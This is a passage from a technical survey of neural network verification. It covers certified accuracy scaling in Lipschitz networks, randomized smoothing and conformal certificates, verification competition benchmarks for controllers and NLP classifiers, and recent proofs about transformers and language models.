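Certified accuracy rose with each increase in width and showed no sign of levelling off. The first doubling of the width added 3.3 points and the second added 3.8. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers added nothing. Within the tested range, larger networks of this architecture generally had higher certified accuracy, contrary to the usual assumption that verifiability declines with size.

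The result for depth is uncertain because Hu and colleagues give two figures for the same combination of 128 layers and a width of 2,048. They list it at 26.8% in one comparison and 28.9% in a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters, and do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, the extra layers did help. The wide network with 32 layers is ahead in both comparisons.

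On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they trained separate models for two radii. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks.

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
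| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The gain over LiResNet at a radius of 1 is large, but the two networks differ in design as well as size. At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter model's certified accuracy was only half a point higher than that of a BRONet that had less than a twentieth of its parameters but was trained with extra images. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet without extra images, so it may not have reached its limit.

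On the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, a larger LipNeXt sometimes did worse:

| Parameters | Generated training images | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

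Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lowered it by 2.6 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones because it has too few images to learn from. The other two rows fit this explanation, since the larger network was better at every radius when trained with extra images made by a generative model. Hu and colleagues did not train the 64-million-parameter version on the extra images, so the table does not show whether more data would have reversed the drop. A larger network may therefore need more training data before its size improves certified accuracy.

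### The cost in ordinary accuracy

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters and no certificates, gets about 76% of ImageNet images right. LipNeXt gets 57% right with 80 times as many parameters when trained for the smaller radius, and 41% when trained for a radius of 1. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks commonly exceed 95% and LipNeXt reaches 92.7% with generated training images.

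A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not in itself lower accuracy. Dividing every score of a network by 32 divides its constant by 32, and neither the answers nor the certified radii change. Accuracy falls when the network is trained under a small constant, because the usual loss rewards large gaps between scores, and such a network can produce a large gap only between inputs that are far apart. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) found that a network trained with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a constant of 32. Developers have to choose how much accuracy to give up for larger radii by setting either the constant or an equivalent parameter in the loss.

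Part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable for any network. If two images from different classes are 1.5 apart, no classifier can get both right with a certified radius of 1, because it would have to give the image halfway between them both labels. Larger radii make such conflicts more common.

The remaining loss of accuracy can shrink as networks grow. In the experiments on 400 classes, increasing LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised ordinary accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 7. A developer with more computing power could therefore improve both, though LipNeXt is still far behind uncertified classifiers on ImageNet.

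### Why a smooth fit may need more parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason to expect size to help in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They consider a network with p parameters and n training examples, each with d input values. The labels contain some random noise. If the network fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has partly memorised them, then its Lipschitz constant is very likely to be at least about

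√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on the fact that, when the input dimension d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant K takes nearly the same value on most inputs. The chance that a given function of this kind matches the noise in n labels is therefore tiny, roughly e^(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the limit above.

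A network can memorise n labels with about n parameters, but it needs about nd, where d is the number of values in each input, to keep its Lipschitz constant small as the data grow. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. These figures are rough scales rather than thresholds, because the formula omits constants and the theorem measures inputs in different units from LipNeXt. The theorem is more useful for showing that quadrupling the parameters halves the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant.

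The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution on which smooth functions are nearly constant, or from a mixture of such distributions. Bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions qualify, but nobody has proved that photographs do. If real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, the relevant d is smaller and fewer parameters are needed. The theorem also assumes that the weights are limited in size, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole dataset.

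Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a necessary condition. A network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but a large one may not learn a smooth fit either, and a verifier may not be able to certify it if it does. The theorem also concerns training examples, whereas certified accuracy is measured on new ones, and the drop on CIFAR-10 at the largest radius shows how much results on the two can differ.

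LipNeXt's results match the theory reasonably well. Its Lipschitz constant stays at 1 at every size, so a version with too few parameters should fit the data poorly. Hu and colleagues report that earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks often fit even small datasets poorly. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy rises as it grows, but this doesn't test the theorem directly, because more parameters usually raise accuracy in unconstrained networks too.

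A network can also be certified without a small Lipschitz constant. For their digit classifiers, Koller and colleagues report a constant of about 10¹⁶ after interval-bound training and about 10⁸ after adversarial training, yet only the interval-trained network could be certified on most images with a single zonotope calculation. Both constants are probably loose upper bounds, since exact values are so hard to compute.

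Bubeck and Sellke's formula counts all parameters alike, wherever they are in the network, which is roughly right for LipNeXt. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, LipNeXt's certified accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 30.0% as the number of layers went from 8 to 128. Interval bounds are more sensitive to the network's shape. In the earlier experiments on interval-bound training, they loosened more with depth than with width, and wider networks still reached higher certified accuracy. Orthogonal layers avoid that loosening. For both kinds of network, the experiments support adding width before adding many more layers.

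## Certificates from random sampling

Unlike the methods described so far, randomized smoothing needs neither a network's weights nor control over how developers build and train it. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and calculates a certified radius from the winning class's share of the votes. The computation per certificate grows only as fast as the computation needed to run the network, so the method works on networks far too large for branch and bound. However, the guarantee is weaker than a proof because it holds with a stated probability and covers the majority vote instead of the original network.

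### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g from it. Given an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

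Suppose f labels a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image as "cat". If an attacker changes the image by δ, the noisy copies centre on a different point. But when the Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the new distribution of copies mostly overlaps the old one. Since f gives the same labels as before in the overlap, the share labelled "cat" can fall only by a limited amount.

To find that limit, Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier would lose the most votes, assuming only that "cat" wins a share p at x. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which answers "cat" on the side where x lies. Only the noise along δ then matters, so the problem has one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For "cat" to win a share p at x, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves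 "cat" with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. In the worst case, a change of length 0.5 cuts the vote for "cat" from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1.16 cuts it to 50%. If the runner-up's share q is known to be smaller than 1 − p, a more general formula gives a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

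The derivation does not involve the network's layers, activations or parameters, so the formula is the same for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method could certify a radius larger than R from the vote shares alone, because beyond R the answer would change for some base classifier with the same shares. A particular network may be robust beyond R, but showing that would require more information about it.

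Later work connected this result to Lipschitz certificates by showing that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share of the vote gives a function of the input with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The noise limits this constant, as the orthogonal layers do in LipNeXt.

### The cost of a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then count its votes among another 100,000. From that count they compute a lower limit on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the limit is above one half, they use it in place of p in the formula; otherwise the procedure gives no certificate. In the example above, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of about 0.989, which reduces R from 1.163 to about 1.145.

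Each certificate for ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 test images, which takes about 15 hours at that speed. LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per image.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, p might be slightly below 1, and at 99.9% confidence the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/n). This gives the following maximum radii:

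| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

The limit on the certified radius applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and is therefore perfectly robust. Each tenfold increase in computation extends the radius by less than the one before. The limit grows in proportion to the noise, but more noise also makes images harder to recognise.

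Researchers are trying to reduce the computation these certificates require. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that searches for a smaller number of samples for each input while limiting the loss of radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also aims to make certification faster.

### Why larger models can help

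The base classifier affects the radius R only through p. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 increases R from 0.64 to 1.16, and raising it to 0.999 increases R to 1.55. A larger model that recognises noisy images more reliably therefore has larger certified radii, and certification time grows only in proportion to the model's running time.

Ordinary classifiers cope badly with this much noise because their training images have none. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 on noisy images and chose the best noise level for each radius:

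| Radius | σ | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

In 2019, smoothing certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. In 2026, LipNeXt certified 22.4% at the same radius with two billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the smoothed network had. The comparison is rough, because the smoothing figure comes from 500 images and each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

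On a dataset of smaller images, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an earlier method that trains a network to be certified. Smoothing with a 110-layer network outperformed the earlier method at every radius, and smoothing with a small network outperformed it at all but the smallest radii. According to them, the small network did well because smoothing doesn't constrain the weights, whereas the earlier method pushed many of them to zero.

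A denoiser is another way to raise p. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues passed each noisy image through a diffusion model, which removes noise, and then through a classifier. Both were large models that other researchers had trained for different purposes. Together the two models count as the base classifier, so the formula still applies. The combination certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019.

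*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a remaining mismatch between denoised images and the images the classifier was trained on. A classifier that handles denoised images better would raise p again.

### What the certificate leaves out

*Position* (2025), a critique of the security that certificates provide, explains that smoothing turns the original model, f, into a smoothed classifier, g, and certifies g. An engineer who certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee about the deployed system. To use the certificate, the system has to take a vote over random samples for every input.

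Classifying an image by vote takes fewer samples than certifying the result. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues could classify an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds. The system returns no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The certificate limits wrong answers but does not guarantee an answer, and an attacker can exploit this. A change just inside the certified radius may leave the correct class with barely more than half the votes, so the system will often return no answer.

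The certificate can also be wrong, because the noisy copies may be unrepresentative. At a failure probability of 0.1%, up to ten in every 10,000 attempts could produce a false certificate on average. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security guarantees must be absolute, and that greater confidence would take many more samples. The first objection is correct by definition, but the second is weaker, because reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many samples for the same maximum radius. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.53σ.

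The choice of distance measure is a more serious limitation. Most competition properties let every input value change by up to ε at once. For an input with d values, such a change can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a certified radius of R covers it only if ε is at most R/√d. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a radius of 1.16 allows each value to change by about 5/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same radius allows less than 0.8/255, which is under one brightness step. Covering 2/255 on ImageNet takes a radius of about 3, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images at that radius.

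Higher resolution partly compensates for this. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels can tolerate more noise than the same picture at 56 by 56. But a different noise distribution is unlikely to solve the problem. In 2020 Blum and colleagues proved that any noise guaranteeing this kind of robustness for every base classifier must grow roughly in proportion to √d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in high enough dimensions the noise overwhelms the image.

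### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also treats the network as a black box. It scores each of m calibration examples by how badly the network did on it. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is no worse than the k-th smallest calibration score is at least k/(m + 1). With 999 calibration images, a new image has at least a 95% chance of scoring no worse than the 950th smallest score. A classifier can use that score as a threshold to return a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 95% of the time, averaged over the random choice of calibration images.

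Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, apply the idea to verification. NNV is a verifier from Vanderbilt University that normally computes a set containing every output a network can produce. For networks too large for this, it has a probabilistic mode, which works as follows:

1. Sample inputs from the input set and run the network on them.
2. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate the large one on those inputs.
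3. Compute all possible outputs of the surrogate with a sound method.
4. Measure the surrogate's errors on fresh calibration inputs, and enlarge the output set by a margin based on the largest errors.
5. Check whether the enlarged set contains any forbidden output.

The surrogate gives the set a useful shape. A simpler version that draws a box around the sampled outputs becomes too loose when the network has many outputs, according to *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the documentation from VeriVITAL, the group that develops NNV.

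Tumlin and colleagues guarantee, with at least 99.9% confidence over the random draw of calibration inputs, that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. This takes 9,230 calibration inputs, the minimum if the second-largest error sets the margin. The number doesn't depend on the network's size. On an object detector, NNV reported that three randomly selected properties held, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each.

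*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which develops the method, lets the user choose any distribution over the input set. The guarantee applies to new inputs drawn from that distribution, not to inputs that an attacker picks. Up to 0.1% of the inputs could produce outputs outside the certified set, and all of them could be counterexamples.

With many inputs, a region much smaller than 0.1% can still be easy for an attacker to reach. Suppose a network fails whenever every input value is in the upper half of its range. These failures make up about 0.1% of the input set when there are ten inputs, but only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of it when there are 3,072. Random sampling would never find a failure in the larger case, but an attacker would only have to raise every value. Smoothing gives a much stronger guarantee against such attacks. Its randomness affects only the estimate of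 p, and if that estimate is valid, the certificate covers every change within the radius.

### NNV's results on CIFAR-100

The 2025 verification competition shows how much this difference can matter. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, NNV reported proofs for 190 and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs conflict with a counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition under two rules. When they accepted only counterexamples that violated the property with no tolerance on the organisers' computers, NNV received no penalty and came first on this benchmark. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 conflicts counted as errors for NNV, and it came last. NNV must therefore have reported "proved" for all 171 properties for which α,β-CROWN had no counterexample, and for 19 of the 29 for which it had one. NNV's own random-simulation search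 found none of the 29 counterexamples.

The probabilistic method probably produced these answers, but the sources do not confirm it. NNV's entry in the competition report describes both the sound methods and the conformal one. It says that the team chose an approach for each benchmark, but does not name the one for CIFAR-100. VeriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* summarises the competition strategy as 100 random samples followed by a sound bounding method.

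The evidence that NNV used the probabilistic method is circumstantial. In the same year, NNV proved only 71 of the 139 true properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, and none for TinyImageNet, whose network is about as large as those for CIFAR-100. It would be surprising if the same sound methods had proved almost twice as many CIFAR-100 properties as the winning tool. NNV also reported proofs for 71 of the 72 properties of the Yolo object detector, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN. Tumlin and colleagues demonstrate the probabilistic method on object detection.

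If the conformal method did produce the 19 disputed answers, its statistical claims may still be correct, because a property can hold for more than 99.9% of randomly chosen inputs and still have a counterexample. But such an answer is not a proof that the property holds for every input. Rounding may also explain some of the disagreement, since the stricter rule did not count the 19 answers as errors.

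In 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, and one whose output breaks the property only within a small tolerance can no longer be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for NNV that year, although NNV still included the conformal method. This is weak evidence that its answers had become more reliable, because the new rule also stops some conflicts from lowering a tool's score.

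### Certificates for language models

Researchers designed randomized smoothing for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so a majority vote over its exact words would rarely have a winner. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* instead sorts responses into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and takes the vote over those categories. For a model that takes images and text, the method can add noise to the image. The certificate then guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the most common category stays the same for every change to the image within the radius. It does not cover changes to the text or guarantee any single response, and errors in the sorting weaken it.

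For text, the noise can be random deletion or replacement of words, since words have no equivalent of a small change in brightness. The certificate then covers a limited number of changed words, but not a rewrite of the whole prompt.

Conformal methods can also filter a language model's claims. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto described a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and removes those below a threshold set using calibration questions with checked answers. If the target is 90%, the remaining claims are all correct for at least 90% of new questions, on average, provided the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The method can meet this target by removing most of an answer, and the 90% is an average over questions, so it is a weak guide to any particular one.

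The simplest statistical certificate is an upper limit on the failure rate. If a tester draws 6,905 prompts at random from some source and the model handles all of them correctly, the tester can be 99.9% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of prompts from that source. The same number of prompts is enough whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion. But a model that passes this test could still fail almost a thousand times a day if it answers a million such prompts daily, and the limit does not apply to prompts chosen to make the model fail.

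## Which properties can be stated, from controllers to language models

A tester only has to recognise a failure to count it. A proof also needs a formula for the inputs it covers and another for the outputs it allows. Engineers can usually write both when the inputs are measurements, such as speeds and distances, but rarely when the inputs are sentences. The largest models mostly handle text, and the difficulty of writing these formulas is part of the reason people can prove so little about them.

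### Networks that take measurements

A robustness property needs only an example and a radius. Other VNN-COMP benchmarks use properties that follow from the network's job. Kaulen and colleagues describe these, among others, and the last two columns give the best tool's results in 2025:

| Benchmark | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | Sensor readings from a machine part | More wear never raises the estimated lifetime (one of three property types) | 39 | 23 |
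| NN4Sys | Database keys, queries or network conditions | The prediction error stays within a limit | 194 | 0 |
| cersyve | State of a control system | Safe states lead only to safe states | 6 | 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Position and motion of a drone | The controller brings the drone closer to rest | 68 | 12 |
| cGAN | Requested distance and four noise values | The image shows a vehicle at about that distance | 9 | 12 |

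The networks from Collins Aerospace estimate a component's remaining useful life from 400 to 800 readings. One of their properties is monotonicity. In its simplest form, for a reading that rises with wear, it requires

f(x′) ≤ f(x)

whenever x′ differs from a recorded input x only by a higher value of that reading. The benchmark tests shifts of 5 to 20%. An engineer can write this property because they know which direction means more wear. The brightness of a single pixel has no such direction.

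NN4Sys covers networks inside computer systems. A learned index, for example, predicts where a database has stored a record, so that the system can search nearby instead of everywhere. If a verifier proves that every key between a and b gives a position between p and q, the system can safely search only that range. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, even though some of these networks have 37 million parameters. The original learned indexes used a tree of networks, in which the first network chose which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so NN4Sys replaced the tree with a single larger network, which was easier to verify.

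Most properties cover a small region around a recorded example, but those in cersyve cover every state within the limits of a control task. Suppose a certificate function h marks a state x as safe when h(x) ≤ 0, and F(x) is the state one step later. The verifier has to prove two things for every x:

- if h(x) ≤ 0, then x obeys the safety limit;
- if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(F(x)) ≤ 0.

Together these guarantee that a system that starts in a marked state will always obey the limit, even though the verifier checked only one step.

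The stability property in LSNC-ReLU works similarly. It uses an energy-like function V, which is zero when the drone hovers at its target and positive everywhere else. If V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in a region around the target, the controller keeps reducing V. In this benchmark, F is itself a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. A proof therefore applies to the imitation and doesn't cover any difference between it and a real drone.

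The cGAN benchmark has a comparable weakness. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a chain and checks that when the requested distance stays within a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly wider one. A proof shows only that the two networks are consistent. If both learned the same error, the vehicle in the image could be at the wrong distance and the property would still hold.

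Generators are still useful because they can give an image network inputs with a physical meaning. The LinearizeNN benchmark contains a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator placed in front of the controller produces each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two noise values, so properties can be written about position and heading instead of pixels. Several tools proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

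Physical laws can also supply properties. In another benchmark, ml4acopf, the networks output settings for a power grid, and the verifier has to show that these settings never break the grid's constraints by more than a set tolerance. One constraint is that the power flowing into each junction must equal the power flowing out. α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 instances.

### A controller together with the system it controls

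A controller's output changes its own next input, so an engineer usually wants a guarantee about the whole loop. The annual ARCH-COMP event compares tools for proving such guarantees. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

These tools start with a set of possible states. They compute limits on the controller's output for that set, then use the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could reach before the controller acts again. The enclosing set becomes the starting set for the next round. Any overestimate carries over into later rounds, so the limits get looser over time.

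The cruise-control benchmark shows what such a property looks like. A car follows another car, which suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap between them must satisfy

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed of the following car.

The proof has to cover every starting position and speed within given ranges. All four tools found one, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is already descending towards it. The property requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. When the tools assumed that the pilot responds with the middle permitted acceleration, they proved the property for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When they assumed the least helpful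 response, the property also failed at 22.5 for the same networks, so whether it holds depends partly on how the pilot responds.

Verification results also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. In a benchmark with a single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller keeps the pendulum's angle within its limits, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. Immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the other three model it as acting every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. Both results can be correct because the tools analysed different systems.

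Training affected the difficulty of verification as strongly as it did for single networks. Two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle have the same architecture, with two layers of 64 neurons. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

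None of the controllers in ARCH-COMP has more than 1,000 neurons, yet some of the benchmarks remain difficult. One controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 successive decisions. Only CORA succeeded, after shrinking each range of starting values to 40% of its original width. In the spacecraft-docking benchmark, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulations suggest that a controller with 512 hidden neurons stays within this limit for 40 seconds, but no tool has proved it for the full range of starting speeds. JuliaReach proved it for a range half as wide. The tools could settle nearly the same instances in 2026 as in 2025.

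These cases are hard because the network interacts repeatedly with a physical system and because of the form of the property. A verifier that could handle far larger networks would not remove either difficulty. But engineers can at least write down the properties they want, because every input is a position, an angle or a speed.

### Why a box of vectors is not a set of meanings

The safeNLP benchmark applies the same methods to sentences. It uses two collections, questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and requests for medical advice, chosen because mistakes could have consequences. EU law, for example, requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Verifiers analyse only a small classifier, which labels each sentence positive or negative from the vector (list of numbers) that the language model Sentence-BERT produces for it.

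To create a property, the designers took a positive sentence and produced variants of it by misspelling it, changing words and asking another language model for paraphrases. They converted the variants into vectors of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The property holds if the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, labels every vector in the box positive. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, reported that 795 held, so even on a network this small, thorough sampling must have missed counterexamples to at least 362 properties.

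Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such regions and the meaning of sentences. Most vectors do not correspond to any sentence, whereas every combination of pixel values is an image of some kind. A box with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and each corner combines extreme values from different variants. A counterexample near a corner may be a vector that no text could produce, so some of the 647 failures may be harmless.

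A proof can be useless for the same reason. If a verified region contains only the sentences used to build it, it offers no protection when a user words the question differently. Casadio and colleagues found that, among regions of a fixed shape around single sentences, smaller ones were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences with the same meaning. Regions built from paraphrases were easier to verify and contained more of these new sentences, partly because their shape fitted the sentences more closely.

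The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's vector falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

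Nobody can list the sentences in a box to check for such errors, because there is no way to recover all the text that produces a given vector. A better language model might place similar meanings closer together, but the proof would still not cover that model.

### Proofs about transformers and language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also proved properties of transformers themselves. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found tighter limits on the products of input-dependent values that make attention hard to verify. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Then xy is at most x, and it is also at most y. An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two limits. The better limit is the smaller of the two, which equals

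x − ReLU(x − y).

The verifier can now treat this ReLU like any other and adjust its slope α, as α-CROWN does. This gives a family of valid bounds, (1 − α)x + αy, and the verifier picks the one most useful for the proof.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. They measured how far they could move one word's vector and still prove that the answer stays the same. The new method did about as well as the earlier one on networks with one layer, but it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large on networks with six. Errors in the limits accumulate over the layers, so a deeper transformer gains more from a better method. The embedding gap applies here too, because most vectors near a word's vector do not correspond to any word.

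In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) separately analysed each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. A head compares a vector called the query with the vectors of other words, then mixes information from the words that match best. The certificate gives an upper bound on how far the head's output can move in a chosen direction when its inputs change slightly.

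Ataei proved that finding the exact limit is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with only two words, but takes polynomial time when the query is fixed. The problem is also tractable when each word can change only to a listed replacement. This case is closer to real language than a ball of vectors, because every permitted input is an actual word.

In tests on five short prompts, Ataei let each word's vector change by up to 0.1% of its length. The gap between each certificate and the worst change a search could find was then at most 10% of the output's total range of movement. When the limit was raised to 1%, only 37% of the certificates were that tight. Ataei's certificates were still tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

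Layer normalisation shows how a transformer's size can loosen the bounds a verifier computes. It rescales each word's vector using the variance of the vector's values. A verifier that bounds each value separately overestimates the nonlinear part of this calculation by a factor of d − 1, where d is the number of values. The factor is 767 for GPT-2 small and grows with the model's width. Ataei's method avoids this kind of overestimate within an attention head by treating the values jointly, but it does not yet certify the whole model.

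Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved a different kind of property about much larger language models in *BEAVER*. They fix a single prompt and ask how likely the model's answer is to pass a check, such as containing no private data or insecure code. Running the model once on a partial answer gives the exact probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). BEAVER uses these probabilities to build a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one.

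Suppose complete answers with a total probability of 0.70 have passed the check, and others with a total of 0.05 have failed it. BEAVER has not resolved the answers that make up the remaining 0.25, so the chance of passing lies between 0.70 and 0.95. Limits calculated this way are valid however early the search stops.

If an engineer calls a prompt risky whenever the chance of passing is below 0.99, this search has already proved that the prompt is risky. To prove it safe, the search would have to find passing answers whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99. That is much harder when answers are long. If the model gives each token of its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003, so the search would have to examine an enormous number of answers to reach 0.99.

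Wadhwa and colleagues accordingly emphasise the prompts they can prove risky. With the same budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many as a method based on sampling. They also tested randomly chosen adversarial instructions placed around the same requests. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of such instructions were risky for every task and model. The table sets these results side by side:

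| Models | Size | What can vary | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' sentiment classifiers | 1 to 6 layers | The vector of one word | Whether the answer can change |
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | about 200,000 parameters each | The vectors that the head reads | How far the head's output can move |
| Five language models tested with BEAVER | 4 to 70 billion parameters | Nothing, since the prompt is fixed | The probability that an answer passes a check |

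The results for the largest models cover the narrowest input set, a single prompt. BEAVER can handle models with 70 billion parameters because it does not have to bound the model's behaviour over a range of inputs. It only runs the model many times, so the computation per step grows in line with the computation needed to run the model. No result here proves that a language model behaves well for every prompt of even moderate length.

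The check also limits what the proof means. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they use checks such as a text search, a code analyser or another trained classifier. If a classifier mislabels some outputs, a proof that relies on it can be wrong about whether those outputs are harmful.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for extending formal guarantees to much more capable systems. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a quantified guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

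The cruise-control benchmark already has a world model (the cars' equations of motion), a specification (the safe gap) and verifiers (the four tools). Dalrymple and colleagues describe more ambitious versions of these components. World models could range from machine-learned simulators, through models audited by human experts, to models derived soundly from physical laws. The most ambitious specification would capture everything people want in every situation, though they do not make the whole approach depend on achieving this.

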